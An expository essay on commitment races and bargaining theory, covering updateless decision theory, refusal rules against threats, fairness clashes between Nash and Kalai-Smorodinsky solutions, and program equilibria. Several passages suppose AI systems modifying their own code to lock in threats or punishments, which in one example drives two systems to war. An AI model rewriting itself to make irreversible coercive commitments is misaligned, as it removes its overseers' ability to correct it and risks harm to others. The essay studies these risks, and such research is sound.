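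These results depend on how commitments work. Ellingsen and Miettinen fixed the chance that a commitment would hold, whatever the player demanded. Dutta let the players decide whether to back down after the cost of doing so had become almost common knowledge. That cost could take any value in a range. A higher demand then leaves less for an opponent who backs down, so the opponent is more likely to stand firm. If both players face the same uncertain cost, the one who demanded more backs down, unless the cost is so high that neither does. Each player therefore prefers to make the smaller of two incompatible demands, and disagreement does not occur in equilibrium.

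Disagreement returns if a player who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole amount at stake, even when the loss is the same for both players. An AI system that binds itself by changing its code may be closer to this case, because it cannot back down if nobody can edit the code afterwards.

How long commitments last also matters. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied players who take turns making offers and can commit only for the current round. The players always agree immediately. The proposer doesn't need to commit, because it can see the responder's commitment before making an offer. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give up than wait for the next round. If a delay of one round reduces the value of an agreement by 10 per cent, then with many rounds and very low commitment costs the responder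 gets about 53 per cent and the proposer about 47 per cent. Miettinen and Perea noted that both players know in advance who will make each offer, so they have no dispute about order. The players would sometimes fail to agree if they expected their commitments to last into later rounds.

People may also avoid clashes because they agree on what is fair. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of players divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or refused it. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both could first commit to a minimum share without knowing the other's choice. A proposer gains nothing by committing, because they can see the responder's commitment before making an offer. A responder who expects the proposer not to commit should commit to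 10 euros.

In practice, both proposers and responders tended to commit to an equal split. By the later rounds they lost hardly any money, while players in the version without commitments still failed to agree fairly often. The equal split gave the players who could commit an obvious way to make their commitments compatible without agreeing on who went first.

### Committing before thinking

In most of these models, the players know the rules and can work out the equilibrium before they commit. *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents who may commit before they have worked out how to bargain and who else they might meet. Kokotajlo applies the argument to consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and they give in to credible threats unless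 they have too much reputation to lose.

Being first depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time, so Kokotajlo gives each agent its own subjective timeline. At each point on its timeline, a consequentialist yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent built a century after another can still be first if it commits before learning about the older agent and if the older agent predicts this commitment before making its own.

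It is therefore risky for an agent to keep thinking about others before it commits, because it may learn what they have committed to and then have reason to give way. In the game with demands of 60, an agent that finds the other already locked in gets 40. If it had locked in earlier and the other had found this out, it would have got 60. The agent thus has an incentive to commit while it still knows little about bargaining and about whom it will face, even though more thought would help it choose a better commitment.

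Kokotajlo compares the timing of commitments to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take most of a pot of money or let the pot grow. Both would gain from letting it grow for a long time, but each does best by ending the game just before the other does. By backward induction, the first player ends the game immediately. Similarly, all agents would benefit from learning more before anyone committed, but each is tempted to commit slightly earlier than the others.

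Becoming updateless is an especially large step because it amounts to making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the consequences of its policy in advance, so it has to decide how long to think before committing. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replied that they do happen, particularly where nobody keeps order, and that AI systems might be more prone to them. A person usually cannot commit to lifelong revenge just by deciding to, but an AI system might be able to by changing its code. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputations. Another objection is that an AI system that fell for an argument to commit immediately would also fall for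 so many other bad arguments that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it.

He also expected AI systems to find it much easier than humans to make their commitments credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt this. Trained systems may be as hard for one another to understand as human brains are, and they may be much less alike. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to dealing with one another. A system might redesign itself so that others could inspect it, but the others would also have to check that it hadn't secretly changed something else beforehand.

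Clashes can still occur when commitments are hard to verify, because a system that changes its code is bound by the change even if nobody else can confirm it. The danger comes from a system overestimating how much others can see of its commitment.

### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents can also clash when neither wants to take advantage of the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into war.

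Both solutions are well-known proposals for what counts as a reasonable agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A player's maximum gain is the most that player could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement.

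Suppose Red and Blue are dividing one unit of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. Red can always use more, and its utility *u*₁ equals its share. Blue gets 2 units of utility for each unit of the resource but has no use for more than half of it. Blue can therefore get a utility *u*₂ of 1 as long as *u*₁ is no more than 1/2. Beyond that point, the most Blue can get is

*u*₂ = 2(1 − *u*₁)

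The Nash solution maximizes *u*₁ × *u*₂, which equals *u*₁ up to *u*₁ = 1/2 and 2*u*₁(1 − *u*₁) after that. This product rises until *u*₁ reaches 1/2 and then falls, so the solution gives Red 1/2 and Blue 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the players equal utilities here, because each player's maximum is 1. Setting *u* = 2(1 − *u*) gives 2/3 for each.

| | Red's utility | Blue's utility | Red's share | Blue's share |
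|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If Red is bound to insist on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Blue on the Nash solution, Red demands 2/3 of the resource and Blue demands 1/2. These demands add up to 7/6, so they can't both be met, and both players get nothing. Red would have got 1/2 by accepting Blue's solution, and Blue would have got 1/3 by accepting Red's.

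Each can also give a sensible argument for its position. If Blue could use the whole resource, its utility would be 2(1 − *u*₁) throughout, and both solutions would divide the resource equally. Blue's limited needs rule out only the agreements that give it more than half. Blue can argue that nobody would have chosen those agreements, so their absence should change nothing. Red can argue that Blue's highest possible utility has fallen from 2 to 1, and that this should count in the bargaining. Nash takes Blue's principle as an axiom, while Kalai and Smorodinsky reject it.

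The players clash only if each holds the view that favors itself. If they held the opposite views, Red would demand 1/2 and Blue 1/3, leaving 1/6 of the resource unclaimed. If each chose one of the two solutions at random before knowing whom it would meet, they would clash a quarter of the time. But a player that knows something about its likely opponents has reason to choose the solution that will usually give it more. The players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment had a simpler problem, because they were dividing a small sum of money and an equal split was obvious to both.

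### Whether agents have to hurry

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) challenges the claim that agents have to commit before they have thought carefully. It considers agents that may never meet but can influence one another by simulating one another. According to the post, such an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the others and sees their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for them to simulate. Neither deadline is close, so an agent can take its time over its commitment as long as it avoids looking at anyone else's.

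This is a good reply if every agent avoids looking. Nobody then gains by committing early, because nobody will see the commitment before making their own. The incentive to hurry returns if some agents look first, since an early commitment may win concessions from them. Commitments may also be incompatible even without haste, because Red and Blue could each think for a thousand years without looking at the other and still settle on different ideas of fairness. According to the post, superintelligent agents would avoid this because they would understand their own biases and each other's well enough to make demands that nearly matched.

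Thought experiments about commitment races often feature an agent so simple that nobody can bargain with it, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. The post's answer, which is close to Yudkowsky's about the cardboard with "defect" written on it, is that if an intelligent being made the rock, others would be dealing with its maker. The maker would also know that others might commit before finding out about the rock, so it would have to choose an ultimatum compatible with theirs.

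A commenter went further and argued that refusing an unfair ultimatum penalizes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent that issued it can no longer decide anything. Hiding where the rock came from would not work for long, because others would come to suspect every rock. Nesov made the same argument about agents disguised as born CDT agents.

Within days, the post's author became less confident, and on April 13, 2025, put the chance that the solution would work at 75 per cent. The author was unsure whether an agent could think carefully about its commitment without accidentally imagining the other side in enough detail to be influenced by that side's threats.

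On April 16 the author described a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent could make an exception for any opponent that had turned itself into a rock before learning of the exception. The agent would then avoid fights with such rocks without creating more of them, because the exception would exclude opponents influenced by it. But if careful agents reason this way, an opponent that commits without thinking will do well, provided it does not know why, and the race could start again.

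The author still thought that part of the proposal might keep small clashes from becoming disasters. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie without seeing the other's demand. Each follows a rule of destroying anything the other takes above 49, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each loss triggers further destruction until both are left with 47. The second part of the rule is meant to deter greed. Without it, a player could demand 70 in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30, and would lose nothing if the guess was wrong.

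If both sides demand *d* per cent and *d* is between 50 and 66⅔, each gets 200 − 3*d* per cent. The total loss is three times the amount by which the demands overlap. The loss is small when both demand 51, but when both demand 60, each gets only 20. If Red and Blue followed the rule, Red would get 1/3 of the resource, Blue would get 1/6, and the other half would be lost. Each would have a utility of 1/3, which is better than war but worse than if they had accepted the other's idea of fairness.

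Making clashes less damaging can also make them more common. If two locked-in players in the original game got 20 each instead of nothing, a player would gain by locking in whenever the other's chance of doing so was below 1/3 instead of 1/5. In the symmetric equilibrium, they would clash about 11 per cent of the time instead of 4, and each would get about 46.7 on average instead of 48. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of war, a milder clash made clashes less common because it reduced what a committed state could demand, whereas here the demand stays at 60. Safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to leave every player no worse off whatever their original strategies, also have to avoid encouraging players to demand more.

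## Refusal rules and updateless policies

Agents in a commitment race hurry because an early commitment can win concessions from anyone who learns of it later. Some theorists think that well-designed agents would remove this incentive. Such an agent would always act as it would have committed itself to act, so it would not need to commit early. It would also respond to unfair demands in a way that left the other side no better off for making them.

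### Choosing a policy before observing anything

An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then chooses the act that looks best. An updateless agent uses its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything, to choose the best policy, and then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. Wei Dai set out this approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it became known as updateless decision theory.

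One of Dai's examples is a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the honest being from his three-player game, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. An agent that has seen heads knows that paying will bring it nothing, so both CDT and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. From the standpoint of the prior, however, a policy of paying is worth

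0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on Less Wrong, explains that a CDT agent would accept a binding agreement to pay if the offer came before Omega scanned the agent to make its prediction. After the scan, the agent would refuse even if it had not yet seen the coin, because it treats the prediction as fixed. An evidential agent would agree at any time until it saw the coin.

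Dai's first version of the theory, which he corrected in 2010, used the prior to choose each act separately, so an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an experimenter shows the agent the result of a coin toss and lets it ask for $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays only if the two answers match. An agent that chooses acts separately will ask for $20 only if it thinks the chance that it would have asked for $20 after the other result is more than 1/3. An agent that compares whole policies will ask for $20 after either result, because that policy brings $20, while always asking for $10 brings $10 and giving different answers brings nothing.

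Policy selection alone does not protect an agent from every blackmailer, since a CDT agent that chose whole policies would still pay in retro blackmail. The agent must also treat other people's predictions as varying with its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with logical counterfactuals, while *Updateless Decision Theory* treats the choice of a policy as evidence about the predictions. A Countess who reasons in either way and expects the Baron to foresee her policy compares 0 for refusing with −10 for yielding. She therefore adopts the policy of refusing and keeps to it even if a threat arrives.

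The same reasoning helps people who make threats. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under CDT she lets it go, because pursuing him would now only add to her losses. An updateless Alice pursues him if her prior gave a low probability to his stealing from someone who carries out such threats. Her policy violates subgame perfection, which Selten introduced to exclude empty threats. An updateless Baron would reveal the affair after a refusal if his prior probability of refusal was below 1/11. If he and the Countess are both updateless, his threats and her refusals are both credible, and the theory does not determine who gives way.

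### Whether the agent still needs commitments

An updateless agent that was offered a chance to bind itself would choose the policy it was going to follow anyway. Supporters of updatelessness therefore say that such an agent needs no separate commitments or self-modification. It also does not have to foresee every threat, because when one arrives, it can work out which response it would have wanted to commit to.

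This claim concerns what the agent will do, but a threat game also depends on what others believe it will do. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that ordinary updating works well in the vast majority of decisions. Other agents may therefore doubt that an agent will ignore what it has learned when the stakes are high. If the Baron mistakes an updateless Countess for an ordinary one, he will threaten her, and she will lose 100 each time she refuses. She would do better to sign a public contract that he could read before making his threat.

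DiGiovanni also questions whether CDT agents have reason to become fully updateless, since they gain nothing causally from acting as though they had influenced someone who never observed them.

### Refusing some of the time

If the Countess always refuses and a threat arrives anyway, she loses 100 instead of 10. She can deter the Baron with a smaller expected loss by refusing at random, since he expects to lose by threatening once the probability of refusal is above 1/11. The table shows what happens if she refuses 10 per cent of the time.

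| Countess's policy | Value of a threat to the Baron | Her loss if he foresees her policy | Her average loss if he threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse 10 per cent of the time | −1 | 0 | 19 |
| Always refuse | −100 | 0 | 100 |

This lowers how sure she must be that the Baron will learn of her policy in time. When her only alternative to yielding was to refuse every time, she needed a probability above 0.9. Refusing 10 per cent of the time is better than yielding if that probability is above about 0.47.

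The Countess must refuse when the dice tell her to, even though paying would then save her 90. A CDT Countess would roll the dice and pay regardless of the result, so they would not deter a Baron who foresaw this. An updateless Countess refuses because the policy was best according to her prior.

She also needs to know the Baron's payoffs. If he gains *g* when she pays and loses *c* when he carries out the threat, she must refuse with a probability above *g*/(*g* + *c*) to deter him. With *g* = 10 and *c* = 100, this is 1/11. With *c* = 10, she would have to refuse more than half the time, and with *c* = 0, even certain refusal would give him no reason to hold back. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends never giving in to a threat from someone whose payoffs are unknown.

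He applies the method to a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 5 by driving on while the other swerves, and loses 1 by swerving alone. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an expected payoff of 2 each. If one of them instead commits to driving on, the other should swerve about 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects about 1.85, less than the coin toss would give.

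### Disagreeing about a fair share

Yudkowsky used the same idea to divide the $10 between the proposer and the responder in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepted every offer, a proposer who knew this would offer her very little. If she rejected every offer below $5, they would both get nothing when a proposer offered $4.99 because he honestly thought it was fair.

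*Ultimatum game* describes Yudkowsky's rule, under which the responder rejects low offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer with $6, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/6. At 83 per cent, she expects $3.32 and the proposer expects $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. The table shows how her acceptance rate falls as offers get lower, and also includes acceptance rates from an experiment with human players.

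| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects under the rule | Accepted by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | Just under 5/6 | Just under $5 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | Just under 5/7 | Just under $5 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | Just under 5/8 | Just under $5 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | Just under 5/9 | Just under $5 | 20% | $1.80 |

People respond to an offer of $4 much as the rule recommends, but they punish lower offers more severely. *Ultimatum game* suggests a reason. If responders accepted $3 about 70 per cent of the time, a proposer would expect only $4.90 from offering it. But if more than one responder in 14 accepted $3 90 per cent of the time, a proposer who could not tell the responders apart would gain by offering $3 to everyone. The other responders have to refuse more often to make up for those who accept too often.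 The Countess has the same difficulty. If she refuses 10 per cent of the time, but more than one in 11 of the Baron's possible victims always pays, he gains on average by threatening them all.

The rule limits the damage when players sincerely disagree. Suppose the responder thinks she is due $6, and a proposer who believes in equal shares offers $5. She thinks he deserves $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/5, and each of them expects just under $4. They fail to agree about one time in five, whereas they would never agree if each insisted on their own idea of fairness. If he also thought he was due $6 and offered $4, she would accept about two-thirds of the time. If she thought she was due $5.01 and he offered $5, they would fail to agree only about once in 500 games.

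The same rule would have helped Red and Blue, who went to war because they had different ideas of fairness. If Blue proposes the Nash solution, Red accepts with probability just under 2/3, which gives Blue an expected utility of about 2/3 and Red about 1/3. If Red proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Blue accepts with probability just under 3/4, and each has an expected utility of about 1/2.

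The proposer needs a rule as well. If a responder rejects everything below $6, a proposer who wants as much money as possible will offer $6, and the responder gains by being stubborn. Yudkowsky would offer $6 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise make an offer the responder will reject, so that she expects slightly less than the $5 she could have had by accepting an equal split. By the same rule, a responder who insists on $9 should get it no more than 55 per cent of the time.

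These rules waste money whenever the players fail to agree, and Yudkowsky accepted this deliberately. Stuart Armstrong had proved that a bargaining solution that wastes nothing gives players an incentive to lie about their utilities. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a version without dice, in which each player starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists outcomes that are progressively worse for both, until the two lists meet. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this to games with any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

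Bargaining over several rounds creates another difficulty. One of Samin's readers noted that if the responder judged each offer separately, a proposer could start very low and raise the offer slightly after each refusal. The responder could refuse every unfair offer after the first refusal, but Samin replied that a proposer could still ask for $9, get it about half the time, and otherwise settle for an equal split, for an average of $7. He suggested that the responder reject every offer until the proposer would not improve it further, and only then use the dice. But the reader pointed out that a proposer may have a legitimate reason to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and the responder may be unable to tell this from a tactic.

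### Why an early commitment might gain nothing

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. His own response depends on what the other player demands, not on when they committed, so they can't escape any penalty for the demand by committing before he does.

In the game of dividing 100, for example, a player can lock in a demand for 60, stay flexible, or follow Yudkowsky's rule and, when the other player demands 60, accept the remaining 40 with a probability just under 5/6. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

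| | Other follows the rule | Other stays flexible | Other locks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player follows the rule** | 50 | 50 | About 33 |
| **Player stays flexible** | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| **Player locks in** | Just under 50 | 60 | 0 |

If everyone else follows the rule, locking in gains nothing, so nobody has a reason to rush to do it. But a player who can't influence the others by following the rule does at least as well by staying flexible, and does better against an opponent who has locked in. The Countess's policy of refusal has the same weakness when the Baron cannot see it. Once some players are flexible, locking in can be worthwhile again. Ignoring the tiny penalty in the first column, locking in is better than staying flexible whenever flexible opponents are more than four times as common as locked-in ones, however many others follow the rule.

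Kokotajlo agreed that agents who followed such rules would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that people would build such AI systems. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not derive the answer from first principles and was describing properties he thought a solution must have. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure whether updateless decision theory was even on the right track.

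### An opponent whose choice does not depend on yours

DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the proposal to demand a fair share and penalize unfair demands. He argues that it prevents conflict only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to one's own policy, and he doubts that either condition holds.

An agent might expect others to adopt the Fair Policy because it has done so itself, as it would if they were its exact copies. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same decision theory without their decisions being so closely linked. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different computational shortcuts. Experience might not make them more alike, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, and they may have faced different ones. They may also enter a dangerous negotiation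 long before they are very good at bargaining.

He also sees no guarantee that the other side will respond to the policy. A player who adopts the Fair Policy avoids adjusting it to the other side's demands, since adjusting would invite exploitation. The other side may reason the same way and commit to a high demand that it avoids adjusting. One reader suggested that an agent might read its opponent's code, see that the opponent would refuse a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that the agent making the high demand can likewise expect its opponent to read its code and give in. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made the same point about blackmail, where both the threatener and the target want a strategy that does not depend on the other's. The commenter thought targets might have some advantage, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but was not convinced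 that it would be enough.

The version of Yudkowsky's proposal without dice has a further problem, which DiGiovanni illustrates with two AI systems. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes clashes milder, Friendly will have less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than verifying what Friendly will do. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because high demands are risky, but he disputes the claim that the Fair Policy guarantees it.

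Some opponents cannot respond at all. Samin recommends treating a stone with a threat written on it like any other threatener, because giving in to stones encourages people to throw them. Dai objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. But if drivers swerve for boulders, agents gain by making themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that drivers should swerve for natural boulders and stand firm against any that someone made to influence others. *Ultimatum game* makes the same distinction, advising resistance to a robot that someone designed to demand $9, but not advising anyone to refuse to harvest a field because it yields unfairly little grain.

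This distinction gives the right answer when the origin of the demand is known, but the agent has to infer that origin from evidence that may be poor. Another of Samin's readers pointed out that companies already use representatives who have no authority to discuss terms, such as customer service staff. Samin thought that a capable agent could negotiate under the same restrictions without creating a representative. Either way, refusing can deter other companies from doing this, but it will not change the terms offered by a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

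A refusal policy also cannot undo a commitment that someone has already made in the mistaken belief that others would yield. If a Baron who has made this mistake threatens the Countess, she loses 9 more on average by refusing 10 per cent of the time than by always paying, and 90 more by refusing every time. Randomizing greatly reduces her losses from such mistakes, but she must still estimate how common they are to tell whether the policy is worthwhile.

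### Which beliefs to commit from

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness leaves open the most important question, which is what the agent believed when it fixed its policy. In the game of dividing 100, suppose two updateless players each start out believing that the other has a 10 per cent chance of locking in. Each expects 54 from locking in and 49 from staying flexible, so both lock in and get nothing, although each has followed the best policy by its own prior. If they had started at 30 per cent, both would have stayed flexible and got 50 each. DiGiovanni similarly describes two updateless agents as back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, since each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's.

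A player could wait to learn more about its opponent before choosing. Soto objects that this gives the opponent power over the choice. In Chicken, a driver who plans to watch the other car and swerve if necessary will avoid a crash, but an opponent who foresees this plan will drive straight. Soto concludes that every agent must trade off the benefits of learning against the bargaining power it gets from ignoring what it learns.

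The trade-off applies to reasoning as well as observation. Omega could play counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, rewarding an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that calculates that the digit is even and lets the result guide its choice will refuse to pay, just like one that has seen the coin land heads. Thinking about an opponent can have the same effect, since even a rough idea of the opponent's incentives is evidence about what it will do.

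Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is true of an agent that can fix the right policy before it learns anything, but Soto was concerned with agents that are still working out their policies. Such an agent might try to learn everything and then decide which facts to use, but that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision did not depend on those facts, the agent would be relying on its prior again, errors included.

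Soto expected most agents to fall between the extremes, updating on only some kinds of information. He thought it less likely than not that superintelligent AI systems would all settle on the same point between those extremes or easily avoid commitment races. He was also unsure which agents would survive longest. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may win a great deal or end up in a ruinous fight, while one that always updates avoids fights but may lose most of its resources to bullies.

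### Revising a policy after a new idea

A prior can also omit a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) considers agents that fix a policy and later think of a possibility they had missed. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps its policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the idea at the start. It then follows the policy that this prior would have favored, among those consistent with its past actions.

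Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will drive on whatever it does, so she adopts that policy. But some drivers are crazy and drive on regardless. If *p* is the probability of meeting a crazy driver, always driving on has an expected payoff of −10*p*. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight has a payoff of −1, because ordinary predictors will then go straight as well. She should therefore be willing to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

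Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers until she sees the other car coming straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes into any crazy driver she meets. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given to crazy drivers. If she settles on one half, driving on would have been worth −5, so she swerves and loses only 1.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It foresees that the sight of an oncoming car will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, so it drives straight at her. She loses 1 to an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version, which keeps the old policy whenever revising it would expose the agent to this tactic. In this game, an agent of this kind drives on and crashes into the crazy drivers. No agent can both always avoid exploitation and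 always follow the policy that its revised prior favors. Macé and colleagues prefer that the agent follow the revised prior, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

The repair depends on choosing the new prior well. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when a new one comes to mind. It does not determine how probable the new one should be. Alice needs that probability to decide whether to swerve, so an opponent who can influence her estimate of it can influence her decision.

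Open-mindedness would help Red and Blue if they had gone to war only because neither had heard of the other's idea of fairness. Once each learned of the other's idea, it could ask what it would have committed to if it had known from the start. DiGiovanni accepts that open-mindedness can correct such oversights. But open-mindedness would not help if each had known of both ideas and gambled that the other would yield, because neither would then learn of a possibility it had overlooked.

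An open-minded agent may also have reason to become closed-minded, even if it is already updateless. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Alice would then gain by binding herself to ignore new ideas before her opponent predicts her choice.

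## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

Alice wants to close her mind early for the same reason that agents race to commit. A conditional commitment might make the hurry unnecessary. An agent could commit early to a policy whose demands depend on what the other side has committed to, and so avoid a clash without guessing. But if the other side does the same, each commitment depends on the other.

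### A regress of conditions

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. An agent that can predict its opponent has no reason to cooperate if the opponent will cooperate anyway. It should cooperate only if the opponent will match whichever move it makes. The opponent applies the same test, so each player's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, and so on without end.

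In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky described this regress as a problem he could solve in two kinds of case but not in general. If the players are in the same position and reason in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, so each prefers the choice that gives them both 2 to the one that gives them both 1. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's behavior depends only on the agent's choice, so the regress never starts. Neither solution helps the Baron and the Countess, who have different options and can each make their choice depend on the other's.

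Conditions can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper solves this by letting each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting act. Suppose each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both charge $450.

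### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This avoids the regress because the programs only compare texts and don't have to predict anything.

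However, even a trivial difference between the programs prevents cooperation. Two players who wrote the same rule in different programming languages would defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for a proof instead of simulating its opponent because two programs that simulated each other would never halt.

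Cooperation and defection both seem consistent for two FairBots, but Löb's theorem determines which one occurs. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate.
2. So if P is provable, P is true, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

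The same theorem made a proof-searching Countess pay the Baron, because she was searching for a proof that would justify giving in. FairBot searches for a proof that would justify cooperating, and it never cooperates with a defector as long as its axioms prove only truths. However, it also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated regardless. A refinement called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

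Simulation can also work if the programs are designed to avoid the regress. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents' code. Such programs respond the same way to opponents that behave alike, even if the opponents' code differs.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also showed that program games have many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as high as the player could secure against an opponent trying to minimize it. Any individually rational outcome that the players could produce by randomizing independently can be reached in equilibrium by some pair of programs. Each program plays its part if the other has the agreed text, and otherwise punishes the other player.

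Kalai and colleagues extended this to outcomes that require the players to randomize together. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. If they randomize independently, the highest equal expected payoff is 3⅛. They could instead sign a contract under which each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. Otherwise, they do the reverse. A player who picks a number at random makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever number the other picks, so each has an expected payoff of 5. If either refuses to sign, the other fights, which leaves the one who refused with at most 2.

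The commitment folk theorem states that, for any finite two-player game, a single set of commitment devices allows every feasible and individually rational payoff to be reached in equilibrium. Each player can still play the original game without using a device.

In a threat game, the theorem allows too many results. Suppose the Baron and the Countess each submit a device to act for them. The worst she can do to him is refuse, which leaves him with 0, and the worst he can do to her is reveal the affair, which leaves her with −100. The theorem therefore allows all the results below, along with any mixture of them.

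| Result | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses and he stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| She pays and he stays silent | 10 | −10 |
| She always pays and he still reveals the affair one time in ten | 0 | −20 |

The theorem doesn't favor any of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that players need a lot of coordination to reach a particular equilibrium. They compared the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They thought talking beforehand would usually solve this. Talking is less likely to help the Baron and the Countess, who want different contracts.

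Even when players choose from a small set of programs, the game can have equilibria with different outcomes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists the 21 basic equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chooses among eight programs. In 16 of them both players always cooperate, in one they both cooperate with probability 11/18, and in the other four they never both cooperate.

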